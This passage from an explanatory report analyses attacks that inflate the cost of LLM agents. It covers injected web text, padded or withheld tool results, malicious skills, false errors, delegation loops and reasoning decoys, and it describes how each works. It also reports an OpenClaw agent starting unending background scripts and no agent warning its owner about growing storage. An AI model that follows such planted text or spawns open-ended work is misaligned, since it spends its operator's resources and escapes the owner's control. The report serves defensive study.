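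Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted the injections they found, which Google's study doesn't do. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They sorted these by objective into six categories, and wasting resources isn't one of them:

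- disrupting or degrading the AI system
- manipulating reputations, for example by demanding positive reviews
- stealing data
- protecting content or personal information from reuse
- identifying AI bots
- overriding the task for no clear purpose.

The closest match is a subcategory of disruption that Khodayari and colleagues call garbage injection, with 8,469 cases. These injections are instructions to produce random strings, repeated nonsense or enough text to exhaust the model's context limit. Some would raise the bill if a model followed them, but the count doesn't separate these from injections that would only spoil the output, so it would be wrong to describe all 8,469 as cost attacks.

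One common template is an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, which would increase the model's output but not its fetching. It appeared on 1,018 hosts (web servers or sites), about half of all those with a confirmed injection. This count may not reflect a widespread attempt to waste output tokens, because a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for most of it. Khodayari and colleagues found an almost identical number of sites, 1,017, with injections in one unusual HTTP header, a field that a server sends along with a page. Many agents never see such headers because their tools pass on only the page's text.

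Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats, and asked for summaries. They checked all 5,200 responses by hand and found that most models did not follow the injections. Small models followed them 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and closed-source models followed them in 5 of 800 runs. The models only had to write a summary, so the test doesn't measure how often an injection would make an agent with a search tool fetch another document.

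An injection with a low success rate can still succeed many times if it stays online. Khodayari and colleagues checked a web archive from a year earlier, and 66% of the pages they could find there already contained an injection.

Both studies began by searching for recognisable phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would miss most of the methods in the warranty example. A note that a page is part one of six contains no such phrase, nor does a reference to a newer schedule, and many legitimate pages contain notes and references like these. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for explicit injections.

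## Why text kept in the context is paid for again

In the warranty example, an attacker's pages make an agent fetch 23 documents instead of two. Reading the 21 extra documents once costs 42 cents, but the agent will probably read them more than once. The host resends the conversation on every call, so if a document arrives before the third call, the company pays for it again on the fourth and every later call in the run.

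The host can't avoid this charge by letting the provider store the conversation. OpenAI offers this storage but still bills all earlier tokens as input on each new call.

### How the total grows

Suppose a run starts with *P* tokens of input, made up of the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's question. Before each later call, the host adds one tool result of *T* tokens and removes nothing. The input to the first call is *P*, the input to the second is *P* + *T*, and the input to the third is *P* + 2*T*. Over *N* calls, this adds up to:

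total input = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

The expression *N*(*N* − 1)/2 is the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1). It is the number of times the model processes a tool result, including repeats. Zhang and colleagues use this formula. It omits the model's earlier output, which the host normally resends too.

The table below uses a starting input of 3,000 tokens, results of 2,500 tokens each (the length of an average web page), and a price of $8 per million input tokens without caching.

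| Model calls | Starting input, all calls | Tool results, all calls | Total input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | $0.32 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 112,500 | 142,500 | $1.14 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 475,000 | 535,000 | $4.28 |

Going from 10 calls to 20 doubles the tokens used for the starting input but multiplies the tokens used for tool results by about 4.2. There are about twice as many results, and the host resends each one about twice as many times on average. The exact factor is 4 + 2/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of calls before doubling, so it approaches 4 as runs get longer.

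If the agent in the warranty example fetches its 23 documents one at a time, it makes 24 model calls, including the one that produces the answer. The total input is 762,000 tokens, which costs $6.10. The clean run, with two fetches and three calls, uses 16,500 tokens and costs 13 cents.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for ordinary conversations and contrasts it with a host that limits the context to a fixed size, where the total grows only in proportion to the number of calls. With a limit of 10,000 tokens per call, the 20-call run in the table could use at most 200,000 tokens instead of 535,000. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system that works roughly this way, in which the coordinating agent gets a fresh prompt each turn with a brief record of completed steps instead of the full history. The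 quadratic growth therefore depends on how the developer built the host, though resending everything is the simplest design.

### How much caching helps

Caching makes the repeated readings much cheaper. In a simple model from *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), the customer pays 1.25 times the normal input price when a token from a tool result enters the cache, then 0.1 times the normal price for each later call that reuses it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a lower multiplier for reuse on some newer models, 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2.

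A token that stays in the context for ten more calls therefore costs 11 times the normal input price without caching, 2.25 times with caching at the 0.1 multiplier, and 1.5 times with caching on Fable 5.2. If caching works perfectly on Fable 5.2, the input for the 24-call warranty run costs 75 cents instead of $6.10. The clean run costs 8 cents, so the attack still makes the run about nine times as expensive.

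About 61 of those 75 cents pay for processing text the first time. On this model, repeated reading would take about a hundred calls to cost as much as the first readings, or about 27 calls with the 0.1 multiplier. The quadratic term remains with caching, but it matters mainly in long runs.

Cached text can be lost during a run. Anthropic's cheapest caching option stores text for five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. If a tool takes longer than that to respond, the host has to pay to store the whole conversation again. On the last call of the 20-call run, this would raise the input cost from about 3.5 cents to 50 cents. Changing the main list of tool descriptions partway through a run also invalidates everything in the cache.

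Some models also cost more per token when the input is long. Anthropic charges 10 cents per million input tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and 50 cents per million for longer ones. Without caching, a prompt of 99,000 tokens costs about one cent, while one of 101,000 costs about five. A padded tool result that pushes the conversation past the threshold raises the price of all the other text in it too.

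*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports tests of caching in more than 500 sessions of web research agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%. Strategies such as leaving tool results out of the cache gave more consistent benefits than caching everything, which sometimes made responses slower. But a host that leaves tool results out pays the full input price for a padded result on every later call.

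The share of an ordinary bill that comes from repeated reading depends on the task and the agent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, analysed a coding agent's work on 500 programming problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase, from setup to final checks. The cost of a call jumped when the agent added new text, such as a file or test results.

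Weinberger and Hozez studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on tasks that averaged about 4.5 turns. They attributed about 75% of the cost to the instructions and tool descriptions and only 3% to tool results. In the formula, these runs had a large *P* and a small *N*, so making a tool result 50% longer would barely have changed the cost.

### Attacks through an approved tool

Zhang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by controlling the results of one remote tool that the agent already had permission to use. The attacker had no access to the victim's account, files, network, model or hidden instructions. The tool could have been malicious from the start, or someone could have compromised it later.

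In their example, a user asks for a report on a data breach and the agent searches for it with the attacker's tool. The result is correctly formatted, looks relevant, lists partial matches, and refers the agent to a second page. The host adds this result to the conversation, so its tokens are billed again when the agent asks for page two and on every call after that.

The attacker can raise the bill by making the tool results longer, getting the model to write more, or keeping the run going for more turns. Zhang and colleagues built six attacks from these three methods and ran them, along with harmless sessions, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. The main dataset has 243 runs with 1,533 turns. The cost analysis added 13 runs, for a total of 256, of which 78 used a model with a list price.

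| Attack | How it works | Sessions with a price | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Padding and a request for another call | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 | 14 |
| Polymorphic | Padding that changes in format and length | 14 | $1.074 | $2.994 | 12 |
| Cross-tool | Results that refer the agent to other tools | 3 | $0.359 | $1.066 | 2 |
| Stealth | Short results at first, longer ones later | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 | 17 |
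| Weaponized output | Requests for long written answers | 3 | $0.062 | $0.808 | 1 |
| Adaptive | Results that grow if the agent keeps calling | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 | 5 |
| None | Harmless sessions | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |

Of the 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, the limit at which one of the paper's defences would have stopped them. The most expensive attack cost 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless session. For comparison, at $8 per million tokens without caching, a run that starts with an almost empty context and receives 1,000 tokens of results per call would pass $3.40 on its 30th call.

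These dollar figures come from applying list prices to all input and output tokens, with no discount for caching. Only nine harmless sessions had a price, and Zhang and colleagues did not pair each attack with a harmless session of the same length. The records for the main dataset also don't include the maximum number of turns or the caching settings. Cost depends strongly on the number of calls, so if the turn limit stopped the most expensive run, a higher limit might have produced a larger bill.

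One short result adds little to the bill. Zhang and colleagues used padding blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens in the direct and cross-tool attacks. Rereading 400 tokens once costs about a third of a cent at $8 per million tokens, and a hundredth of a cent from the cache on Fable 5.2. An attacker needs much longer results, or many more of them, to run up a bill of several dollars.

Input tended to grow much more when the agent kept going for longer. On Llama 3.3, all nine direct attacks ended within two turns. The stealth attack, which begins with short, harmless-looking results, led to about 17 times as much repeated input on average. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, growth in input correlated with the number of turns (0.79) and the number of tool calls (0.81).

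Zhang and colleagues also recalculated 44 attacked runs as if each had stopped after two, three or four turns. Input grew about four times as much in the more affected group of models as in the less affected group over the full runs, but only about 1.5 times as much with the shorter limits. Much of the apparent difference in vulnerability between models was therefore a difference in how long they ran. This is only a correlation, since a model that is easier to mislead may also make longer runs for other reasons.

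### Comparisons with the same number of calls

A run can be expensive because the attacker's text is resent, but also because the model writes long answers or keeps fetching new material, so a large bill alone doesn't identify the cause. To measure the cost of retention, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with three ways of handling earlier tool results. The host kept them in full, replaced them with short notes of where they came from, or replaced them with summaries of the relevant facts. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model call. The 12 tasks, such as adding numbers or finding a majority vote, each had three tool steps. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, hosted by Groq, and Mistral Small 4.

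In the main comparison, each tool result repeated the facts from earlier steps, so the agent didn't need the older results. Each result also contained meaningless data. The costs in this experiment account for caching.

| Model | Extra cost of keeping full results, compared with dropping them | Compared with summarising them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 35.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.3% | 21.2% |

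Keeping the full results cost more in 47 of 48 comparisons. In the exception, the model used fewer input tokens when the host dropped the older results, but wrote enough extra output to make that run slightly more expensive. The differences were typically around a hundredth of a cent per task because the models were cheap and the tasks were short.

This experiment is better evidence about retention than the headline dollar figures, because it kept the task and model the same and changed only how history was handled. But an agent may need earlier results to finish its task, so they can't always be dropped. Removing text can also make an agent do more work. In Weinberger and Hozez's tests, compression sometimes led the agent to search again, run more tests or take extra turns. The most aggressive compression removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results but raised the bill by 6.8%.

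Zhang and colleagues also compared three of their attacks with harmless sessions in which the agent made exactly four tool calls over four turns. All 40 sessions completed this sequence. The costs again include caching discounts.

| Attack | Cost relative to a harmless session, GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Stealth | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive | 1.19 | 1.24 |

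The attacks multiplied the cost by 0.88 to 1.31. On GPT-OSS-120B, the stealth attack cost less than the harmless session, probably because its results start small and the run ended before they grew much.

An attack can cost 136 times as much as a harmless session in one part of a paper and at most 1.31 times as much in another. The formula explains most of this difference. When both runs have four turns, the attacker can only change the length of the tool results and the model's output, and the run ends before many tool results accumulate. A run of four calls processes tool results six times in total, while a run of 20 calls processes them 190 times.

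Keeping old text in the context also raises the cost of harmless sessions. Zhang and colleagues estimated what each four-turn session would have cost if the agent had taken the same steps without resending any history. Before caching discounts, the harmless sessions cost 56% more than this estimate on GPT-OSS-120B and 66% more on Mistral Small 4. The direct attacks cost 68% and 79% more, respectively. Because both kinds of session include the cost of rereading old results, most of that cost cancels out in the ratio between their total costs.

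Caching contributed less to the small ratios. It halved the total cost of the four-turn sessions on Mistral Small 4 but reduced it by less than 1% on GPT-OSS-120B, where only 2% of the input came from the cache. If caching were the main reason for the small ratios, they should have been much larger on GPT-OSS-120B, but they were slightly smaller.

The choice of baseline has a bigger effect. Even after caching discounts, the attacked four-turn sessions cost 16 to 37 times as much as the input to their first call. A harmless session also costs far more than its first call, so these ratios overstate how much the attack raised the cost of the task. The paper's headline figure of 14,293 also uses the first call as its baseline, but it counts input tokens rather than dollars.

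A small calculation separates the effect of padding from that of extra calls. Suppose that a run starts with 3,000 tokens, an honest tool returns 1,000 tokens each time, and a malicious one returns 2,000. The total input, in tokens, would be:

| Model calls | Honest results | Padded results |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 250,000 | 440,000 |

If both runs make four calls, padding raises the total by a third, close to the largest increases in the matched sessions. If both make 20 calls, it raises the total by 76%. Padding can never more than double the total, however long the runs last, because each padded result is only twice as long as an unpadded one.

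An attacker who can keep the agent working can do much more damage than one who can only make its tool results longer. Prolonging the run from four calls to 20 multiplies the input by 14 if the results are honest and by 18 if they are padded. Padding and prolonging together raise the input to 24 times that of the honest four-call run. With perfect caching on Fable 5.2, the padded 20-call run would still cost about eight times as much as the honest four-call run.

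## How injected text keeps an agent from finishing

An attacker can cost the victim far more by prolonging an agent's run than by padding its tool results. To prolong the run, the attacker has to influence when the agent stops, which for most agents depends on text the attacker may have written.

### How an agent decides to stop

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, a different team from the one behind *Backdoor in the Loop*, describe three ways for an agent to stop:

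- The host asks the model whether the task is complete. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, works this way.
- The host watches for a reply that contains a final answer or no further tool call. The agent in the warranty example stops like this.
- Something outside the model checks the work, such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves correctly), a comparison with a known answer, or a person who has to approve the result.

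Most production systems end a run when the model judges the task complete or when it stops making tool calls. The two rules are similar, because a model that requests another search is treating the task as unfinished, even if it was never asked whether the task was done. Under both rules, the model's reply depends on everything in the context, so whoever wrote a web page the agent has read can affect whether the run continues.

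Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found a loop with no fixed limit in Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code calls the model, adds the model's web search messages to the conversation, and repeats this as long as the model keeps requesting tools. The code doesn't count the rounds or track the time. The loop can exit, but Hou and colleagues don't accept this as a limit because it depends on the model's output. A turn limit set by the host would end the run whatever the model outputs.

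An outside test, such as a unit test, is harder to influence because text on a web page can't make faulty code pass. However, unit tests can't check work such as a market study. A failed test also usually sends the agent back to work, so an attacker who can make the test fail can prolong the run. For example, an outsider might add an impossible test to a shared code repository.

### Making finished work look unfinished

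Xu and colleagues tested whether planted text could keep an agent working after it had what it needed to finish. They assumed an attacker who could edit one source that the agent would read and who knew roughly what kind of task it had, but who couldn't see the agent's instructions or watch the run. They tested the agent with eight models on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and other tools.

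The injections followed ten strategies in four families:

- Progress manipulation misreports how much of the task remains.
- Cognitive bias exploitation appeals to authority, to effort already spent, or to what experts supposedly do.
- Task structure manipulation adds requirements that depend on each other in a circle or never run out.
- Reward shaping uses praise or invented scores to favour more work.

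Each of the ten strategies ran five times on each task, for 3,000 runs per model. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as they did without an injection, but three of the strategies slightly shortened Kimi K2 Thinking's runs.

Xu and colleagues then built a program, also called LoopTrap, that adapts the injection to its target. It uses trivial questions to find out which kinds of text prolong a given model's runs, writes an injection for the specific task, and revises it after failures. The adapted injections multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most.

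| Model | Steps with fixed injections | Steps with adapted injections |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× |
| Grok-4 | 3.36× | 4.07× |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.50× | 3.87× |

Adapting the injected text made little difference to GPT-4o mini, which already did badly, but it turned Gemini 3 Pro from one of the more resistant models into the most affected. Good results against a fixed set of injections are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from this attack.

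The gap between 2.33 and 3.57 overstates what adaptation adds, because the lower figure includes strategies that don't suit the model. When Xu and colleagues used only the best fixed strategy for each model, the average was 2.61. The program also saw how the target behaved after each attempt, so a real attacker would have to rehearse on a similar agent first. The success rate of 86.3% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 20 rounds of attack doubled the number of steps, but someone who plants a single page doesn't get 20 rounds with each visitor.

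Injected text had less effect on tasks with checkable answers. Appeals to authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by 1.68 on mathematics, where the model can verify its own result. Praise multiplied them by 3.71 on history questions, where another source might always add something, but by only 1.68 on science questions. The warranty question falls in between because its answer is a single number, but the agent can't easily rule out that a newer schedule has replaced it.

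In one example, GPT-4o had to find which two capitals in ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian countries, are furthest apart. It took about six steps without an attack, seven with a generic injection, and 24 with an injection written for the question. In 17 of those 24 steps, it searched six websites for a table of distances that none of them had. Its final answer was the same as with the generic injection.

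All the tool results in these experiments were simulated. Software generated plausible search results and pages for each task, so broken links and login screens didn't affect the comparison. A real search engine might never have shown the agent the attacker's page, or might have returned a good table of distances at once. The experiments show how models respond to injected text once they read it. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are old as of late 2026.

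The step counts are also a poor measure of monetary cost. If the host resends everything and each result has 2,500 tokens, going from six calls to 24 multiplies the input by nearly 14. Xu and colleagues report that tokens rose by a factor of only 3.93. That figure is hard to interpret because the increase in tokens is almost exactly 1.1 times the increase in steps for every model and method they tried. Actual token counts would normally vary more, so the reported figures add little to the step counts.

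### A tool that withholds its result

In the LoopTrap attacks, the agent already had its answer and could have stopped. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agent can't stop because it doesn't yet have the result it needs. The attacker runs an MCP server with a tool the agent has good reason to use. When the agent calls the tool, the server replies that the request is in progress and asks for another call. Each call must include a long, meaningless argument that the model has to write out. If the model shortens the argument, the server asks it to try again. The server returns the correct result only after a set number of valid calls.

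The task really is incomplete, so better judgement about whether it is complete wouldn't help here. The agent would have to decide that the tool isn't worth the effort, then find another one or give up. Many legitimate services require several steps before they release data, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, GLM-4.5-Air, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from DeepSeek. They used 261 questions from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks for tool use. The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

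| Model and benchmark | Output tokens, normal server | Output tokens, malicious server | Factor | Success, normal | Success, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The widely quoted factor of 658 comes from the combination with the fewest output tokens under attack. The factor is so high because Mistral Large produced only 87 tokens with a benign server, compared with 57,255 under attack. At $40 per million output tokens, the 87 tokens would cost about a third of a cent and the 57,255 would cost $2.29. Seed-32B's attacked runs would cost $3.40, although its factor is only a tenth as large.

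Most users would still have got a correct answer. Under attack, a run counted as successful only if the agent made the long calls and answered correctly, so the lower success rates partly reflect runs in which the agent didn't make those calls. Success rates fell more for some models than for Llama 3.3. For example, Qwen3's fell from 94.6% to 80.5% on ToolBench.

The attack needed multiple calls to reach these totals because providers cap the length of a single response, here at 16,384 tokens. For a company that runs its own models, the harm is lost capacity. During the attack, other work on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed.

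Zhou and colleagues ran all of these experiments in a simulator, with prepared tool results and questions that needed only one tool. A deployed agent usually has long instructions and several tools, often including one that runs code.

### The same attack on a deployed agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Users can extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Dong and colleagues wrote a skill that requires a fake verification procedure before it returns an ordinary result. A skill's publisher has more influence than the author of a web page, because OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every model call.

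They ran the skill on three commercial models at three intensity levels, from two required stages to five. Requests using the skill consumed 2.74 to 16.40 times as many input tokens as ordinary requests. The table gives median results for the most intense version. Its costs use list prices without caching discounts, so actual bills would be lower.

| Model | Ordinary request | With the skill | Increase in input tokens | Increase in output tokens |
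|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.02 | $0.29 | 16.40× | 4.77× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.87× | 5.10× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.19 | $1.01 | 5.12× | 15.55× |

The attack made agents generate far fewer output tokens than the simulator results would suggest, mainly because the agents could run code. Gemini wrote part of the long argument directly, then switched to a script to generate it. DeepSeek used a script almost from the start. None of the three medians exceeded 5,333 output tokens, compared with more than 57,000 for every model in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The two studies used different models and procedures, so the difference can't be attributed to scripting alone.

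Scripts didn't remove the cost of the extra calls, because every stage of the fake procedure resends the instructions and history, and an ordinary OpenClaw request already contains 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. Most of this input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the skill would still raise input costs about 16-fold on Gemini, 3-fold on Claude and just over 2-fold on DeepSeek, excluding the charge for cache storage.

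The 16-fold increase may be somewhat high. It is measured against the median of ordinary requests, and in a single pair of matched Gemini runs the increase was 8.9-fold. The attacked run made nine more model calls than the ordinary one and took 56 seconds longer, which a user might notice.

At the highest intensity, the run with Claude cost a dollar and ended without the expected result. The conversation had outgrown the context window, and OpenClaw had condensed it. Dong and colleagues call this a costly failure. Their token count for the run is partly an estimate, because it adds a full context window to the tokens processed after condensing. This was the most expensive run of all, but a study that counted only successful attacks would leave it out.

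### Retries after false errors

An attacker who controls a tool can also answer a valid request with an error, and the agent will often try again. The error message can be very short because most of the cost comes from resending the whole conversation with each retry. If the context already holds 50,000 tokens, each retry costs 40 cents at $8 per million tokens, or about one cent on Fable 5.2 if the provider has cached the text.

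Agents sometimes have to retry because legitimate tools fail too. These tools can also report an error or a timeout when an action has succeeded, and an agent that simply repeats the action may place an order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes software that checks whether the action has already taken effect before allowing a retry. This would also stop some retries after an attacker's false error, but only if the check doesn't go through the attacker's tool.

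Hou and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops like these and confirmed 68 without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Of these, 17 were retry loops, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents. In a project called LiteRAG, the code ignores the parser's errors and keeps asking the model for a plan until the parser accepts its format, with no limit on the number of attempts. An outsider could keep the loop running indefinitely with text that led the model to produce badly formatted plans.

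Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop of this kind, but the method only finds loops visible in the code. It can't detect an agent that stays within its limit and makes no progress. Hou and colleagues didn't attack running agents, so it's unclear how easily an outsider could trigger the loops they found.

There is less evidence that retries raise costs in practice. The Clawdrain skill rejects badly formatted arguments and prompts for them again, but in the two successful runs that Dong and colleagues break down, the attack added no retries. The extra calls came from the required stages.

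### Agents that hand work to each other

Many agents can start other agents. *Spine* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex can open child sessions and Claude Code can call subagents. A subagent gets its own context, which keeps the details of its work out of the main conversation.

Delegation can also keep a task from finishing even when agents agree on whether it is done. *LCM* (2026), which presents a way to manage long contexts, describes an agent that gives its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt. The subagent does the same, creating an endless chain of agents that never do any work. Each new agent starts with a short context, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, not quadratically. If each one reads 3,000 tokens of instructions at $8 per million, a chain of 100 costs $2.40. The cost grows faster if every agent passes the task to two others, since ten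 levels then contain 1,023 agents and cost about $25.

Caching may help less with several agents than in a single conversation. *Spine* points out that ordinary caching can't reuse text that two agents share if different text comes before it. If ten subagents read the same document, the operator may pay full price each time.

To prevent runaway delegation, LCM requires a subagent to declare which part of its work it is handing over and which part it will keep. A subagent that would keep nothing can't delegate. LCM's tests with this rule produced no runaway delegation, but they don't show how often it would happen without the rule.

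An attacker who controls only web pages can make a group of agents pass a task around in a circle. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) built a group of agents with separate roles, such as shopping and research, and asked it to read customer reviews before buying a product. The shopping agent read on one page that a second agent had to take part. The research agent was then shown a page with an instruction to hand a task back to the shopping agent. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack and detected it in 92% of trials. A single agent with the same tools was immune because it had no other agent to hand the task to.

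This attack denies service more than it raises costs. CrewAI, the software that connected the agents, treats a handover as a tool call that must return before the conversation continues. When the shopping agent started a second handover before its first had returned, the run crashed and the spending stopped. Software that allowed nested handovers might let the loop continue until it reached a limit.

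In a livelock, agents keep running without crashing but never finish the task. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a version in which a malicious agent gives a task to an honest one, asks for the result back, and repeats this indefinitely. The honest agent's owner pays for most of the work. The attacker needs their own agent in the group, which is plausible where companies let their agents deal with other companies' agents.

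### Loops among live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The team became interested in loops when two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. This was a false alarm, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

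A researcher who didn't own the agents then tried to create a real loop by asking one agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. The agent stopped after about three minutes. The researcher next asked it to record each check in the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause another change. Instead of looping, the agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Such scripts use the server's processor time rather than model tokens, but they keep running after the conversation ends.

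Two agents asked to compare notes also stopped on their own, though only after one mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself. The attempt that worked was a plain instruction to both agents to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question, which kept them going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They designed a protocol for working together, and one scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

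The nine-day loop cost little. Even if all 60,000 tokens were output tokens priced at $40 per million, the total would be $2.40, or about 27 cents a day. A single attacked request to Mistral Large in *Beyond Max Tokens* used nearly as many tokens. A loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost when the agents write only occasionally, though a slow loop is also less likely to set off a spending alert.

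In this study, the agents started open-ended work at the owner's expense for someone who wasn't the owner. The researcher gave the instructions directly in the chat, which makes this direct prompt injection, so the study doesn't show that a planted document would have had the same effect.

Some of that work outlasts the conversation. In another test, a researcher asked two agents to remember everything they discussed. Each agent created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher also sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents didn't warn their owner about the growing storage use.

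Shapira and colleagues measured storage in this test, not tokens. A memory file adds to the model bill only when an agent reads it again. If a host loads a 50,000-token file at the start of every run, the file adds 40 cents to each run's first call at $8 per million tokens without caching, regardless of the user or task. A turn limit wouldn't prevent this charge, because even runs that end within the limit would load the file.

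## Retrieved text that makes the model reason longer

A turn limit also doesn't stop an attack that adds no turns. Suppose the agent in the warranty example fetches its two documents, but one of them contains a long logic puzzle and a reason to solve it. A reasoning model may work through the puzzle in hidden reasoning tokens before it answers. The employee still gets the correct warranty period. The log has the same two fetches and three model calls as a clean run, and only the token count on one call looks unusual. If the puzzle takes 7,000 tokens, it adds 28 cents to a run whose input normally costs 13 cents.

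OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) described models that sometimes reasoned far longer than a task's difficulty justified and seemed stuck in unproductive loops, which it called "nerd sniping". A month later, Kumar and colleagues released the first version of OverThink, which deliberately causes this kind of excessive reasoning.

### Unrelated problems in retrieved pages

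The attacker in OverThink can edit something the application will read, such as a web page, code repository or email, and can send test questions to the model or a similar one. The attacker can't change the user's question or see inside the model. The aim is to make the model reason much longer but still give its normal answer without mentioning the extra problem, since a strange answer might lead the user to investigate.

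Kumar and colleagues call the extra problem a decoy. To choose one, they measured how many reasoning tokens three models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1) used on different kinds of problem.

| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process (a calculation about a series of choices with uncertain results) | 14,932 |
| ARC (visual pattern puzzles) | 11,200 |
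| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning with trick questions) | 2,030 |
| Quantum problems | 1,464 |

The models used more than twice as many tokens on a Sudoku as on an Olympiad problem, though most people find the Sudoku far easier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when they can check many small steps, find mistakes and go back. A model that can't tell whether a step is right would stop exploring sooner. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the measurements show that a defender can't judge the risk of a page by how difficult its contents look.

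For their largest test, they added the same general-purpose text, built around a Markov decision process, to the material supplied with each question. The questions came from three collections. FreshQA asks about facts and comes with Wikipedia articles, SQuAD asks about short Wikipedia paragraphs, and MuSR asks for conclusions from clues scattered through a story. They tested nine models. These are the results for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model:

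| Task | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Factor | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91% | 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% | 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74% | 72% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34% | 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56% | 64% |

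The attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in every row. The factors range from 6 to 46 mainly because o1 normally does so little reasoning on SQuAD questions. At $40 per million output tokens, each attacked answer would cost an extra 25 to 29 cents. The planted text is only about 330 tokens, so reading it costs about a quarter of a cent.

The factors of 13 and 46 appear in the paper's abstract. The abstract's figure of 12 for MuSR comes from a different model, o4-mini, on object placement. A smaller test with 50 questions gave a higher result for FreshQA. When Kumar and colleagues fitted the text to each page and tuned it to prolong reasoning, GPT-5's token count rose by a factor of 27.7, from 560 to 15,500. The general-purpose text raised it by a factor of only 6.4 in the same test, but the fitted text takes an attacker more work for each page.

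Accuracy fell more on some other models. On murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%. Some versions of the planted text also failed. In one case, the model treated the calculation as irrelevant to a murder mystery and answered from the story alone. In another, it skipped most of the calculation and assumed a result.

In the coding-agent tests, the decoys were in README files, source code or skill files. There were 30 poisoned tasks of each kind. Skill files had the largest effect:

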